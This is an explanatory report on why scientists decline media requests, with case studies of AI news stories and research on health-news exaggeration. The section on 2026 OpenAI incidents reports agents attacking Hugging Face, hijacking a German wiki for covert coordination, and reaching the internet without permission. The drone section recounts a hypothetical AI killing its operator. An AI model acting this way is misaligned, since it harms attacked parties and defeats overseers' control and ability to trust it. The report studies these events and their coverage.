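In *Trust undone*, Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2026) measured how far scientists trust journalists to use their words well. In April and May 2023, their invitation reached 45,703 scientists in Germany, of whom 4,089 (about 9%) gave usable answers. Each respondent imagined being approached by a journalist from one randomly chosen type of outlet, such as a tabloid or a public broadcaster, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the journalist would, for example, report their information correctly or concentrate on the facts that mattered.

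Most of the scores were low. Confidence that the journalist would concentrate on the right facts averaged 2.3, and 1.7 for tabloids. National newspapers scored highest on accuracy, at 2.8, still below the middle of the scale. The scientists' willingness to talk to the media averaged 2.9.

Scientists who were unhappy with coverage of the COVID-19 pandemic trusted journalists less, and those who trusted journalists less were less willing to talk to them. Trust accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness overall, which is meaningful for a survey of this kind but leaves most of the variation unexplained. It accounted for nearly 13% when the imagined request came from a local newspaper and under 2% when it came from a tabloid.

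Marcinkowski and colleagues conclude that the pandemic made scientists less willing to talk. Their data can't establish this, as they more or less admit in discussing the study's limits. They questioned each scientist only once, after the event, so they can't distinguish scientists who became less willing because of the pandemic from those who already disliked reporters and would have disliked the pandemic coverage anyway.

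Hype is a particular grievance among AI researchers. *The challenges and writing practices of communicating artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Gallagher, Avgoustopoulos and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 108 machine-learning researchers and treats hype as one of the main difficulties in communicating their work. One of the researchers in Flanders complained that journalists usually know little about AI and "often want to put a twist on a story". Such experiences probably reduce trust in much the same way, but neither study tested whether they led researchers to refuse interviews.

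### Harassment

A scientist who trusts a reporter can still dread the audience's reaction. The surveys that Peters reviewed mostly concern routine interviews, and he deliberately excluded controversial fields. Mendy and Karlsson (2025) studied one such field in *Coping with an antagonistic climate*. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they interviewed 30 researchers in Sweden who work on climate change and its effects, most of them chosen because they held large grants.

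Of the 30 scientists interviewed, 21 had experienced a bad encounter with the public or an interested group, such as farmers or politicians, or had seen a close colleague go through one. Appearances on radio or television commonly brought abusive emails and phone calls, and several interviewees had turned down television invitations because they expected more abuse. Elsewhere in the research, scientists rarely link particular refusals to a particular cause.

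Some incidents were much worse than rude emails. A foreign news outlet recut one researcher's interview so that the answers seemed to respond to different questions, and viewers threatened the lives of the researcher's future children. The researcher's institution blacklisted the outlet. Someone posted on Facebook that another interviewee drove a diesel car, along with the interviewee's address. One researcher found being called dishonest worse than being threatened.

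Swedish law requires publicly employed academics to share research with society, and state bodies there must answer letters from the public. Several interviewees were troubled by the idea that they owed a reply to people who had insulted them. One suggestion was to answer only the emails that contained a question. Support from universities varied. In one case, critics campaigned for months to have a paper retracted, and a colleague thought the university had thrown the paper's author "under the bus".

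Thirty interviews can show how harassment silences people, but not how common this is. Mendy and Karlsson's list had more than 50 researchers on it, and those with a story to tell may have been more willing to be interviewed, but anyone who had withdrawn from public life altogether might have refused. Harassment also did not silence everyone. Some interviewees had become more determined to explain their research, and some left Twitter but kept speaking elsewhere.

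Climate researchers have faced organised opposition for decades, and AI researchers may have faced less so far. The petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's home suggests that this may not last.

### When the employer decides

These surveys mostly reached academics. Fewer than 4% of the scientists in *Trust undone* worked in a company's research department, and Bao and colleagues surveyed only university faculty. But a researcher at an AI company may have no choice about whether to answer a reporter.

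Universities can also keep researchers from responding, often without meaning to. In *Overstretched comms teams struggle to help researchers engage with the media*, Bithell credits researchers who spoke during the pandemic with saving lives, but warns that press offices now struggle to support this work. If a press office doesn't pass on a request until the next day, the reporter gets no comment from a professor who would gladly have given one.

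A company can restrict what its staff say in several ways. A press policy typically requires them to send reporters' questions to the communications team, and those who ignore it may lose their jobs. A confidentiality agreement covers secrets such as unpublished test results, and usually still applies after the person leaves. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public information, so a former employee bound by one could be unable to point out flaws in the company's published safety report.

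OpenAI used non-disparagement clauses until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused even though he expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

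Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Within days OpenAI promised former employees that it would not take their equity, and released them from the clause unless it also bound the company. The episode shows that a leading AI company had a contract designed to keep former staff quiet, and Kokotajlo's case shows how much it could cost to refuse. But we can't tell from it how many of the others would have talked to a reporter if they had been free to.

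The change did not address confidentiality. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce any agreement that forbids criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted staff to be free to raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They thought companies should not retaliate even against people who published confidential information about risks, if every other route had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

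Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, so employees of AI companies don't all feel equally constrained.

Lawmakers have since protected some of these people, but mainly when they talk to officials. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from preventing or punishing certain disclosures about catastrophic risks. It covers employees whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The law doesn't mention journalists. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, proposed similar protections for reports to regulators and Congress.

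European rules go a little further. Under the EU's AI Act, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the Act from August 2026. It can protect someone who goes to the press, but normally only if official channels have failed or in special circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public.

Whistleblower laws also have little to do with most press requests. Suppose a reporter asks a safety researcher at one company whether a rival has tested its new model properly. Her answer would be an opinion about the rival, based on what it has published, and would not expose wrongdoing by her employer. If her company's press policy forbids her to answer, these laws are unlikely to help her.

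### Which causes have the best evidence

Seniority and previous contact with journalists are the strongest of the measured predictors. Peters found the link with seniority in a large sample from five countries, and Voicu found a striking link with previous contact, though in a small sample. The Flemish survey found no effect of academic position, but it was too small to be strong evidence against Peters's finding. Both predictors partly reflect whom reporters call, so they are better evidence about who ends up in the news than about who refuses.

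The expectations of colleagues and employers come next. Two surveys in different countries found similar results, though both measured only what scientists said they were willing to do. A large study examined trust in journalists, but trust explained little of the variation. Training comes last because the only comparison among AI researchers can't show whether they were trained before or after their media appearances.

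Among the reasons researchers give, lack of an invitation is the best supported for AI researchers, followed by lack of interest, but the evidence for both comes from one self-selected sample. Far more scientists mention being misquoted, but most of those who fear it talk to reporters anyway. Harassment has led some climate researchers to refuse television interviews, and it could be a major or minor cause in AI. Fear for one's reputation seems a weaker reason, since only 7% in Flanders mentioned it and scientists who do appear in the media seldom report much criticism.

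Employers' restrictions don't fit in either list. Their existence is better documented than that of any other cause, because the evidence includes OpenAI's contracts and the company's decision to abandon them. No one knows how many press requests go unanswered because of such restrictions, and researchers who have signed these agreements may not be free to say.

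## What happened when AI stories went unanswered

Surveys can suggest why researchers don't answer a reporter's email, but not what happens to the story afterwards. Five well-known AI stories allow a rough comparison because they differed in who knew the facts and how soon those people spoke. They concern two Facebook chatbots, a Google engineer who thought a language model was sentient, a US Air Force drone, a secret OpenAI project, and a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents acted without permission.

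These five stories are easy to reconstruct because they became famous, but that also makes them a poor sample. Nothing remains to study when a reporter drops a story because they can't reach an expert, or because an expert persuades them it is false, as happens on Fiona Fox's favourite days at the Science Media Centre. The five stories can therefore show how a claim spreads once it is in the news, but not how often claims get there because experts didn't respond.

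| Story | When it spread | First answer from people who knew the facts | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots | 29 July to 1 August 2017 | 14 July, in an interview, then 31 July, in a public complaint | Copied articles and talk of a robot uprising |
| Google's LaMDA | From 11 June 2022 | 11 June, in the first article | Hardly any gap |
| Air Force drone | Around 1 June 2023 | 2 June | A professional society's account of a talk |
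| OpenAI's Q* | From 22 November 2023 | No detailed answer | Guesses based on the project's name |
| Attack on Hugging Face | From 16 July 2026 | 21 July | The victim's own account |
| German wiki | From 4 September 2026 | 5 September, months after the events | Outside researchers and unnamed employees |

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

On 14 June 2017, Facebook's AI research laboratory described an experiment in training chatbots to haggle. Two bots had to divide a few objects, such as two books, a hat and three balls. Each bot valued the objects differently and didn't know the other's values. If they hadn't agreed after ten rounds, both scored nothing. According to *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own language unfolded* (2017), a timeline by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, the main advance was that a bot could simulate how the conversation might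 go before choosing what to say. In some runs the researchers rewarded the bots for good deals but not for good English, and the bots drifted into lines such as "Balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers then changed the rewards so that the bots would keep to English.

Reporters who asked about the bots early got useful answers. In June, a writer for The Atlantic asked a linguist whether the bots' exchanges counted as language. The linguist recounts in his Language Log post, *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, that he began by admitting that linguists don't get to decide how people use the word. On 14 July, the design site Co.Design quoted two of the researchers, Mike Lewis and Dhruv Batra. Batra compared the bots' phrases to shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of something. Lewis said the team had wanted bots that could talk to people.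 The article also included the sentence "Then they stopped it", which the technology forum Slashdot quoted at the top of its summary, *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*.

The panic began two weeks later. In the meantime, Elon Musk had told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, Mark Zuckerberg had called such talk irresponsible, and Musk had replied that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited. Facebook's odd chatbots now seemed part of a bigger story. On 29 July the website Inquisitr presented them as a step towards the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets took the story from IANS. BOOM found that Inquisitr and several other sites had copied only selected parts of the bots' strange dialogue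 from Co.Design. IANS also wrongly dated the incident to just after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

The Mirror, the Sun and the Telegraph were among the British papers that ran alarming headlines on 1 August, all based on the June blog post, according to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017). In *No, Facebook Did Not Panic and Shut Down an AI Program*, McKay (2017) reported for Gizmodo that one tabloid did find an expert, a robotics professor who said that similar technology in military robots "could be lethal".

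Batra replied on 31 July with a post on his Facebook page, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". Facebook issued no statement, and Batra didn't answer BOOM's email asking for more. Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. On 1 August, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) quoted two outside researchers. Zachary Lipton, about to join Carnegie Mellon University, said the bots were no more sentient than "a bowl of noodles", and Ryan Lowe of McGill University said the behaviour was common and nothing to worry about. Lipton also partly blamed corporate laboratories, which he thought promoted their results far too aggressively.

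Facebook's researchers had explained their decision on the record two weeks before the panic, in the article from which other sites took the dialogue. Another statement on 29 July might have reached IANS before it sent the story to its subscribers, which is a good reason for a company to watch what people write about its research. It would have made less difference to websites that already had Lewis's explanation and didn't use it.

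The claim was also hard to correct because it was partly true. McKay conceded that Facebook had shut down the bots' conversation. Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped those particular experiments, and Co.Design's writer thought the bots had probably been switched off briefly while the researchers reprogrammed them. The reason for stopping was dull, so the accurate story made a much weaker headline than "Facebook shuts down AI".

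### LaMDA, 2022

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was sentient while he was testing it. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June 2022. The article included Google's response that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It also quoted two sceptics, Emily Bender, a linguist, and Margaret Mitchell, who had once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. Lemoine posted an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA the same day. By the next day, the psychologist Gary Marcus had published an essay calling the claim of sentience "nonsense on stilts", and other researchers were making similar criticisms on Twitter.

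News outlets around the world still reported the story, and it returned to the news in July when Google dismissed Lemoine. But reporters who rewrote the Post's article had the denials available, and the disagreement between the engineer and everyone else was a large part of what made the story news. The experts' replies may also have prolonged the coverage, since each was something new to report.

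Experts could respond quickly to the claim that LaMDA was sentient because they needed little from Google. They couldn't try LaMDA, but they had the transcript and knew how engineers build such models. Whether that is enough to settle the question of sentience is partly a matter for philosophers, and some replies sounded more certain than the science of consciousness allows. Still, outsiders had enough information to form an opinion, whereas they had no way to judge whether a secret test had taken place.

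### The Air Force drone, 2023

In its online account of a May 2023 summit in London, the Royal Aeronautical Society reported that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The confusion started when people began sharing this account, according to a news report of 3 June reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023). Few reporters would have thought they needed an AI researcher as well, because they had a named officer with a relevant job speaking at a respectable event.

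The Air Force denied the story on 2 June, very soon after it went viral but more than a week after the talk. Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes a statement from Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who said the service had run no such simulation. She suggested that Colonel Hamilton's remarks had been "taken out of context". Hamilton, however, told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The society added his explanation to its website the same day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*.

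Hamilton stood by the warning when the story was corrected, saying that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realise that the outcome was plausible, according to PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*. An AI safety researcher could have explained before 2 June why a machine rewarded for destroying targets might treat its operator as an obstacle. But the researcher would have had no way to know that the test was imaginary, and the explanation might have made readers more confident that it had really happened.

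### Q*, 2023

On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. Its sources linked the discovery to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could reportedly solve some mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild.

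OpenAI declined to comment. A spokesperson said only that Mira Murati, a senior executive, had told staff about the media reports without commenting on their accuracy. A person familiar with the matter told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* a week later, he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which came close to confirming that the project existed.

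Outside researchers had almost nothing to work with except the name. In reinforcement learning, the training of a system through rewards, Q* is the usual symbol for the best result an agent can expect after taking a given action. A* is a well-known method for finding the shortest path. People used these two symbols to construct detailed theories of what OpenAI had built. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told his followers to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*, then guessed that it was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning.

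Some answers came out slowly. In March 2024, OpenAI summarized a law firm's review and said that concerns about product safety had not led the board to dismiss Altman. In July, Reuters reported that the company was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*, and in September OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The project was real, and the people who had guessed that it was a method for better reasoning were roughly right. The more alarming claim, that a discovery had frightened staff and contributed to Altman's dismissal, was never as well supported.

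Companies have ordinary commercial reasons not to describe unfinished research, and OpenAI was in the middle of a crisis. But because it said nothing, outside experts could only guess or decline to comment, and the public lost very little when a researcher declined.

### OpenAI's agents, 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had already reported the attack to the police but did not know who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face during a test (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, in *Time*). Altman called it "a significant security incident" in a statement reported the next day (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

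Experts were easy to find, and Booth quoted people from a testing company, a research institute and two policy organisations within three days. But several of the experts he spoke to stressed that it was hard to judge how serious the incident was, because OpenAI had not said how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had. OpenAI didn't respond to his request for comment.

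One way around the shortage of facts was to use documents that were already public. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that experts had compared the incident with OpenAI's published safety policy. Under that policy, the company will halt development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger until it has adequate safeguards. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading these models had reached that level. He admitted that the wording left room for dispute, because the threshold depends on the severity of the security flaw a model can exploit, and nobody outside the company knew enough about that. OpenAI didn't say whether the models had met the threshold, but it promised a technical report, which it published in August.

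OpenAI had also not disclosed that, in the spring, another group of its agents had taken over a largely dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. Outside researchers noticed in August and gave their findings to Reuters, which broke the story on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI first replied that it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it had not had a chance to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). That is a weak answer from a company whose own agents are the subject, though it would be fair from a professor whom a reporter asks about an unpublished paper.

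A day later, OpenAI acknowledged what had happened and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It did not say when it had found out. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026), unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' allegation was about executives more broadly.

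In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that OpenAI had known about the wiki even before the attack on Hugging Face. He noted, as part of his evidence, that someone had visited the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses just before the agents' activity stopped. This suggests that somebody at the company had noticed, but it doesn't show whether senior staff were told. Mowshowitz also complained that OpenAI had excluded the wiki from what two outside research groups could investigate.

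OpenAI said in its defence that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The law was unclear too. According to Booth, recent laws in California and New York cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

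The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI made no announcement, but not why it wouldn't answer a direct question. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to tell them. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that some members of the European Parliament wanted the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report on themselves.

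On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest to October, nearly a year before. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published the same day, says the company observed the behaviour in the last six months. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI noticed the October incident only months after it happened, so a decision to keep quiet does not explain all of the delay. The company also set itself deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, though complex cases can take longer.

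On Friday 25 September, OpenAI reported that an agent had reached the internet without permission the previous Sunday, and said it was pausing training. Three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had disclosed the incident within five days, whereas disclosure of the wiki incident had taken months and the involvement of a news agency. But the research firm Transluce had also found evidence that one of OpenAI's agents might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend as the unauthorized internet access. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not replied to questions about this by the time of publication.

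Reporters had no reason to ask about the wiki, so having more professors willing to comment would not have brought it to light any sooner. It came out only because researchers went looking, employees talked without permission, and reporters had time to connect what the researchers found with what the employees said. Expert comment was more useful afterwards, when people such as the founder of the Midas Project could explain that American transparency laws didn't cover what had happened.

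### How a gap spreads

When outlets copy one another, a single unchecked article can look like several independent reports. A reader in Delhi who saw the Facebook story in two places might reasonably have thought that two newsrooms had confirmed it. Both had probably taken it from IANS, which got it from Tech Times, which got it from Inquisitr. An outlet that rewrites another's article may not ask anyone for comment, so who answers the press matters less than it seems.

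Headlines tend to become more dramatic as a story spreads. Co.Design's "Then they stopped it" became "shut down", and then one site that McKay quoted said engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* reported that the company had acted because "things got out of hand". The body of an article can be much more careful than its headline. The Independent's headline said that Facebook's robots had shut down after starting to talk in their own language, but further down the article said that the researchers had not panicked and had only wanted the bots to behave differently. Even a report of Batra's complaint repeated the error. IANS's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017) said he was criticising coverage of "Facebook shutting down one of its AI systems", as if the shutdown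 were a fact and only the tone were in dispute.

Readers who try to check such a story may find only articles that repeat it. Breaking news easily produces the data voids that boyd described, because people search with the words of the claim, and nobody has a reason to write a page containing those words until the claim appears. Facebook's blog post had explained the work clearly two weeks earlier, but it was about negotiation and used different words. Someone who searched for "Facebook AI shut down" on 30 July 2017 was therefore likely to get the articles that had caused the alarm. This is an inference from how search engines match words to pages, since none of the accounts of the episode includes the search results from that weekend.

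A rebuttal can fill the void only if it uses the same words as the story, as Gizmodo's did by putting "Facebook", "panic" and "shut down" in its headline. Repeating an obscure rumour carries the risk boyd warned of, but the chatbot story was already widely reported by 31 July, so Batra risked little by using the phrase. The Q* void was harder to fill. Thousands of people were searching for a term whose only established meaning was in reinforcement learning textbooks, and the people who could have written a useful page worked at OpenAI.

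Software now adds to the copying. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. The wiki takeover happened in spring 2026, but one summary, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), gives its start as May 2023, and another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), gives spring 2024. The monitor carries a warning that its contents are not the OECD's official views, but a student or a chatbot looking up past incidents could easily miss it and repeat a wrong date. The mistake may have come from news articles that said "this spring" without giving a year, in which case experts could not have prevented it by responding to journalists.

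### Whether a faster answer would have helped

Press offices consider speed very important, and Fox's rapid reactions depend on it. These stories don't show whether answering quickly works. The Air Force answered within about a day of the story spreading and Google answered in the first article, yet both stories spread widely. But quick answers could still usually work, because the stories they stopped would not have become famous.

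The kind of question reporters had seems to matter more. Outside researchers can judge whether a transcript is evidence of sentience, or whether chatbots often drift away from English, so LaMDA and the Facebook bots are the best cases here for the view that researchers should answer the press. For the drone, Q* and the wiki, the public needed to know what had happened, and only the organisation concerned could say. In those cases a researcher with no inside knowledge could justifiably decline to comment, or could say which facts were missing, as *Time*'s experts did.

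The choice of expert mattered too. The robotics professor in the tabloid answered a press request, and readers would have been better informed if he hadn't. Lipton and Lowe worked in machine learning and gave The Register an accurate account within days. This fits the complaint that reporters ask the wrong experts, though two quotes in a technology publication and one in a tabloid are little evidence for it. Experiments are a better test than a few famous cases of whether adding a good quote to an article changes what readers take from it.

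An answer also has to appear where the next reporter will see it. Google's denial was in the article that everyone else rewrote, while Batra's was on his own Facebook page. Even then, reporters may leave the answer out, as other sites did with Lewis's explanation in the Co.Design article. One reason may be that his explanation would have left Inquisitr without a story, whereas Google's denial improved the LaMDA story by giving it two sides.

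### How far the corrections travelled

Newsrooms handle even early, definite corrections unevenly, as the drone story shows. PC Gamer changed its headline to say that the drone had never turned on its masters, although the page's web address still describes the drone killing its operator. Task & Purpose kept its headline, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* (2023), but added the denial to the text and noted that it had updated the story. TWZ also added an update to *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*. Someone who saw only the headline would have learned the truth from PC Gamer but not from the other two.

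Editors could not correct copies on social media. Full Fact had to deal with a screenshot of the society's original text, which did not change when the society amended its page. On 2 June, the day of the denial, somebody posted an Instagram video claiming that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, published its check three days later (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*). The people who watched the video over that weekend probably did not read the check on Monday.

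The correction to the Facebook story was eventually accepted, at least by people who write about the media. In a Guardian essay quoted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, Lipton later described watching the story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap". *If software is narrative*, a scholarly article on an early chatbot, opens by describing the episode as a "worrying story" that news media told around the world. The Hindu had printed an agency's version on 1 August 2017, the day after Batra's post. Its readers' editor later returned to the story in a column, recalling that it had sent a shiver down his spine.

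A newspaper seldom goes back to an agency story in this way. But a column about journalism reaches people interested in journalism, and none of these sources includes a count of how many of the original readers saw a correction. Researchers could roughly estimate that number for the drone and chatbot stories from old traffic figures and social media shares, if the outlets and platforms still have the data and will release it.

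Reuters' report about the German wiki was true, so it needed confirmation rather than a correction. Q* was at least a real project. A reader who had learned from the chatbot and drone stories to dismiss every strange story about AI would have been wrong about the wiki, and throughout 4 September nothing OpenAI had said publicly would have changed that reader's mind.

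## Whether an expert's comment changes an article

Health news offers better evidence than famous stories do of how an expert's comment affects an ordinary article. Newsrooms write thousands of stories about medical research, and anyone can check whether a reporter overstated a result by comparing the article with the scientific paper.

### Outside experts and exaggeration

*Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether articles that quote an independent expert exaggerate less. It combined two collections of university press releases and the news articles that followed them. There were 668 news articles from Britain in 2011 and 185 from the Netherlands in 2015.

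They looked at one common kind of exaggeration, presenting a correlation as a cause. If wine drinkers get more cancer, the cause may be the wine, or it may be that they also smoke more. Coders scored the strongest claim in each text from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant the text didn't mention a relationship, and 2 meant it said there was none. Correlations and hedged claims ("wine might cause cancer") scored 3, "wine can cause cancer" scored 4, and "wine causes cancer" scored 5. An article counted as exaggerated if it scored higher than the scientific paper and both claimed some relationship.

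Only 7.5% of the British articles and 7.0% of the Dutch ones contained a new quote from an outside expert, although all the newspapers the team contacted considered such quotes important. Reporters mostly quoted the scientists whose study they were covering, and 64% of the British articles copied a quote from the press release.

Some newsrooms do much better. *How do the media report cancer research?* covered eight years of cancer stories on the BBC website and found that most included outside comment. But ten of the 12 most frequent commentators came from one charity, Cancer Research UK, so the BBC's reporters also kept going back to the same sources.

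Bossema and colleagues could test 658 articles for exaggeration. They found exaggeration in six of the 46 that quoted an outside expert (13%) and in 172 of the 612 that didn't (28%).

The team reports this as an odds ratio of 2.6. Articles without an outside expert are only a little more than twice as likely to exaggerate as articles with one (28% against 13%), but readers could easily take the odds ratio to mean that they are 2.6 times as likely. Odds are the number of articles that exaggerate divided by the number that don't. Out of 100 articles without an outside expert, about 28 exaggerate and 72 don't, so the odds are 28 divided by 72, or 0.39. Out of 100 articles with one, about 13 exaggerate and 87 don't, so the odds are 0.15. Dividing 0.39 by 0.15 gives 2.6. Even if the experts caused the whole difference, adding one to each of 100 articles that lacked one would prevent about 15 from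 exaggerating, and about 13 still would.

The finding also depends on very few articles. At the 28% rate for articles without an expert, about 13 of the 46 articles with one would have exaggerated. Six did, which is about seven fewer. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.1 to 6.3, so if 28% of articles without an expert exaggerate, the true figure for articles with one could be anywhere from 6% to 26%.

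### Better reporters or better quotes

The experts may not have caused the difference. A reporter who has time to find an outside expert probably also has time to read the paper carefully, and might have written an accurate article without the quote. An editor who leaves room for a second opinion may also leave room for caveats. A content analysis can't separate these explanations, because it covers only the published articles.

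One result counts against the simplest version of this objection. A quote that isn't in the press release suggests that the reporter did extra work, so if diligence prevented exaggeration, articles with new quotes should have exaggerated less often. But about 28% of them exaggerated, compared with 26% of articles without a new quote. The figure for new quotes rises to 30% if the 46 articles with outside experts are left out, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Still, ringing a study's author is much easier than finding an independent expert who will read the study before the deadline, so reporters who found one may have been unusually careful.

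What an expert says probably matters more than whether the article quotes one. Authors sometimes volunteer doubts about their own work. One told the Guardian that she couldn't tell whether cocaine had changed her subjects' brains or whether people with such brains were more vulnerable to the drug. But Bossema and colleagues found that few of the new quotes were like this. More often, the quotes summarised the findings, stressed their importance or called for more research.

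Outside experts can also add to the excitement. In a 2014 post on the blog Cost of Living, the researcher Gabrielle Samuel discussed British coverage she had analysed of two studies that used brain scans to look for awareness in patients in a vegetative state. Nearly a third of the newspaper articles used comments gathered by the Science Media Centre (SMC). In these comments, scientists gave some caveats but also called the findings "remarkable" and a "huge step". Samuel thought this was partly because the SMC had approached only scientists. She also interviewed patients' families, who recognised that the technology was important, but many thought better everyday care would do more for them.

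Experts presented as independent sometimes have conflicts of interest or lack relevant expertise. Bossema and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical news in which a quarter of the commentators had no relevant academic or clinical expertise. More than half of the comments involved an academic conflict of interest, such as a rivalry, and a third involved a financial one.

The scoring system may understate what a good comment does. The BBC reported a study that linked chocolate to a lower risk of heart disease, and quoted a dietician from the British Heart Foundation. She said that people who wanted to reduce their risk had much better places to start than "the bottom of a box of chocolates". The coders scored only the strongest claim in an article, so a quote like hers could not improve the article's score, however much it helped readers. The scoring also leaves out every article that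 an editor dropped because an expert had criticised the research.

### What scientists can do before publication

Much of the exaggeration in health news is already in the press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced and the news articles that followed. A third of the press releases about correlational studies made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Two in five press releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper, and 36% of those about animals, cells or simulations went further in applying the results to people. Bossema and colleagues later reused the British news articles from this study.

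News articles usually followed the press release, whether or not it was accurate:

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of articles that exaggerated when the press release did | Share when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Presenting a correlation as a cause | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 86% | 10% |

For causal claims, the gap is 63 percentage points, about four times the gap that Bossema and colleagues found between articles with and without an outside expert. This comparison is also only a correlation. Some findings are tempting for everybody to exaggerate, so a study suggesting that chocolate is good for the heart might get an exaggerated press release and exaggerated articles even if no reporter read the release. But reporters read press releases and copy from them, so the releases very probably cause some of the exaggeration.

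Sumner and colleagues found little sign that cautious press releases are less likely to get coverage, though scientists and press officers may worry that they are. Half of the press releases with accurate causal claims led to at least one article, compared with 57% of the exaggerated ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Their paper received wide publicity, and universities may have responded to it. According to *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, 28% of press releases about correlational studies overstated causation in 2014, and 13% did in 2015. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small enough that the drop could be ordinary fluctuation, and the fall in exaggerated news was not statistically significant.

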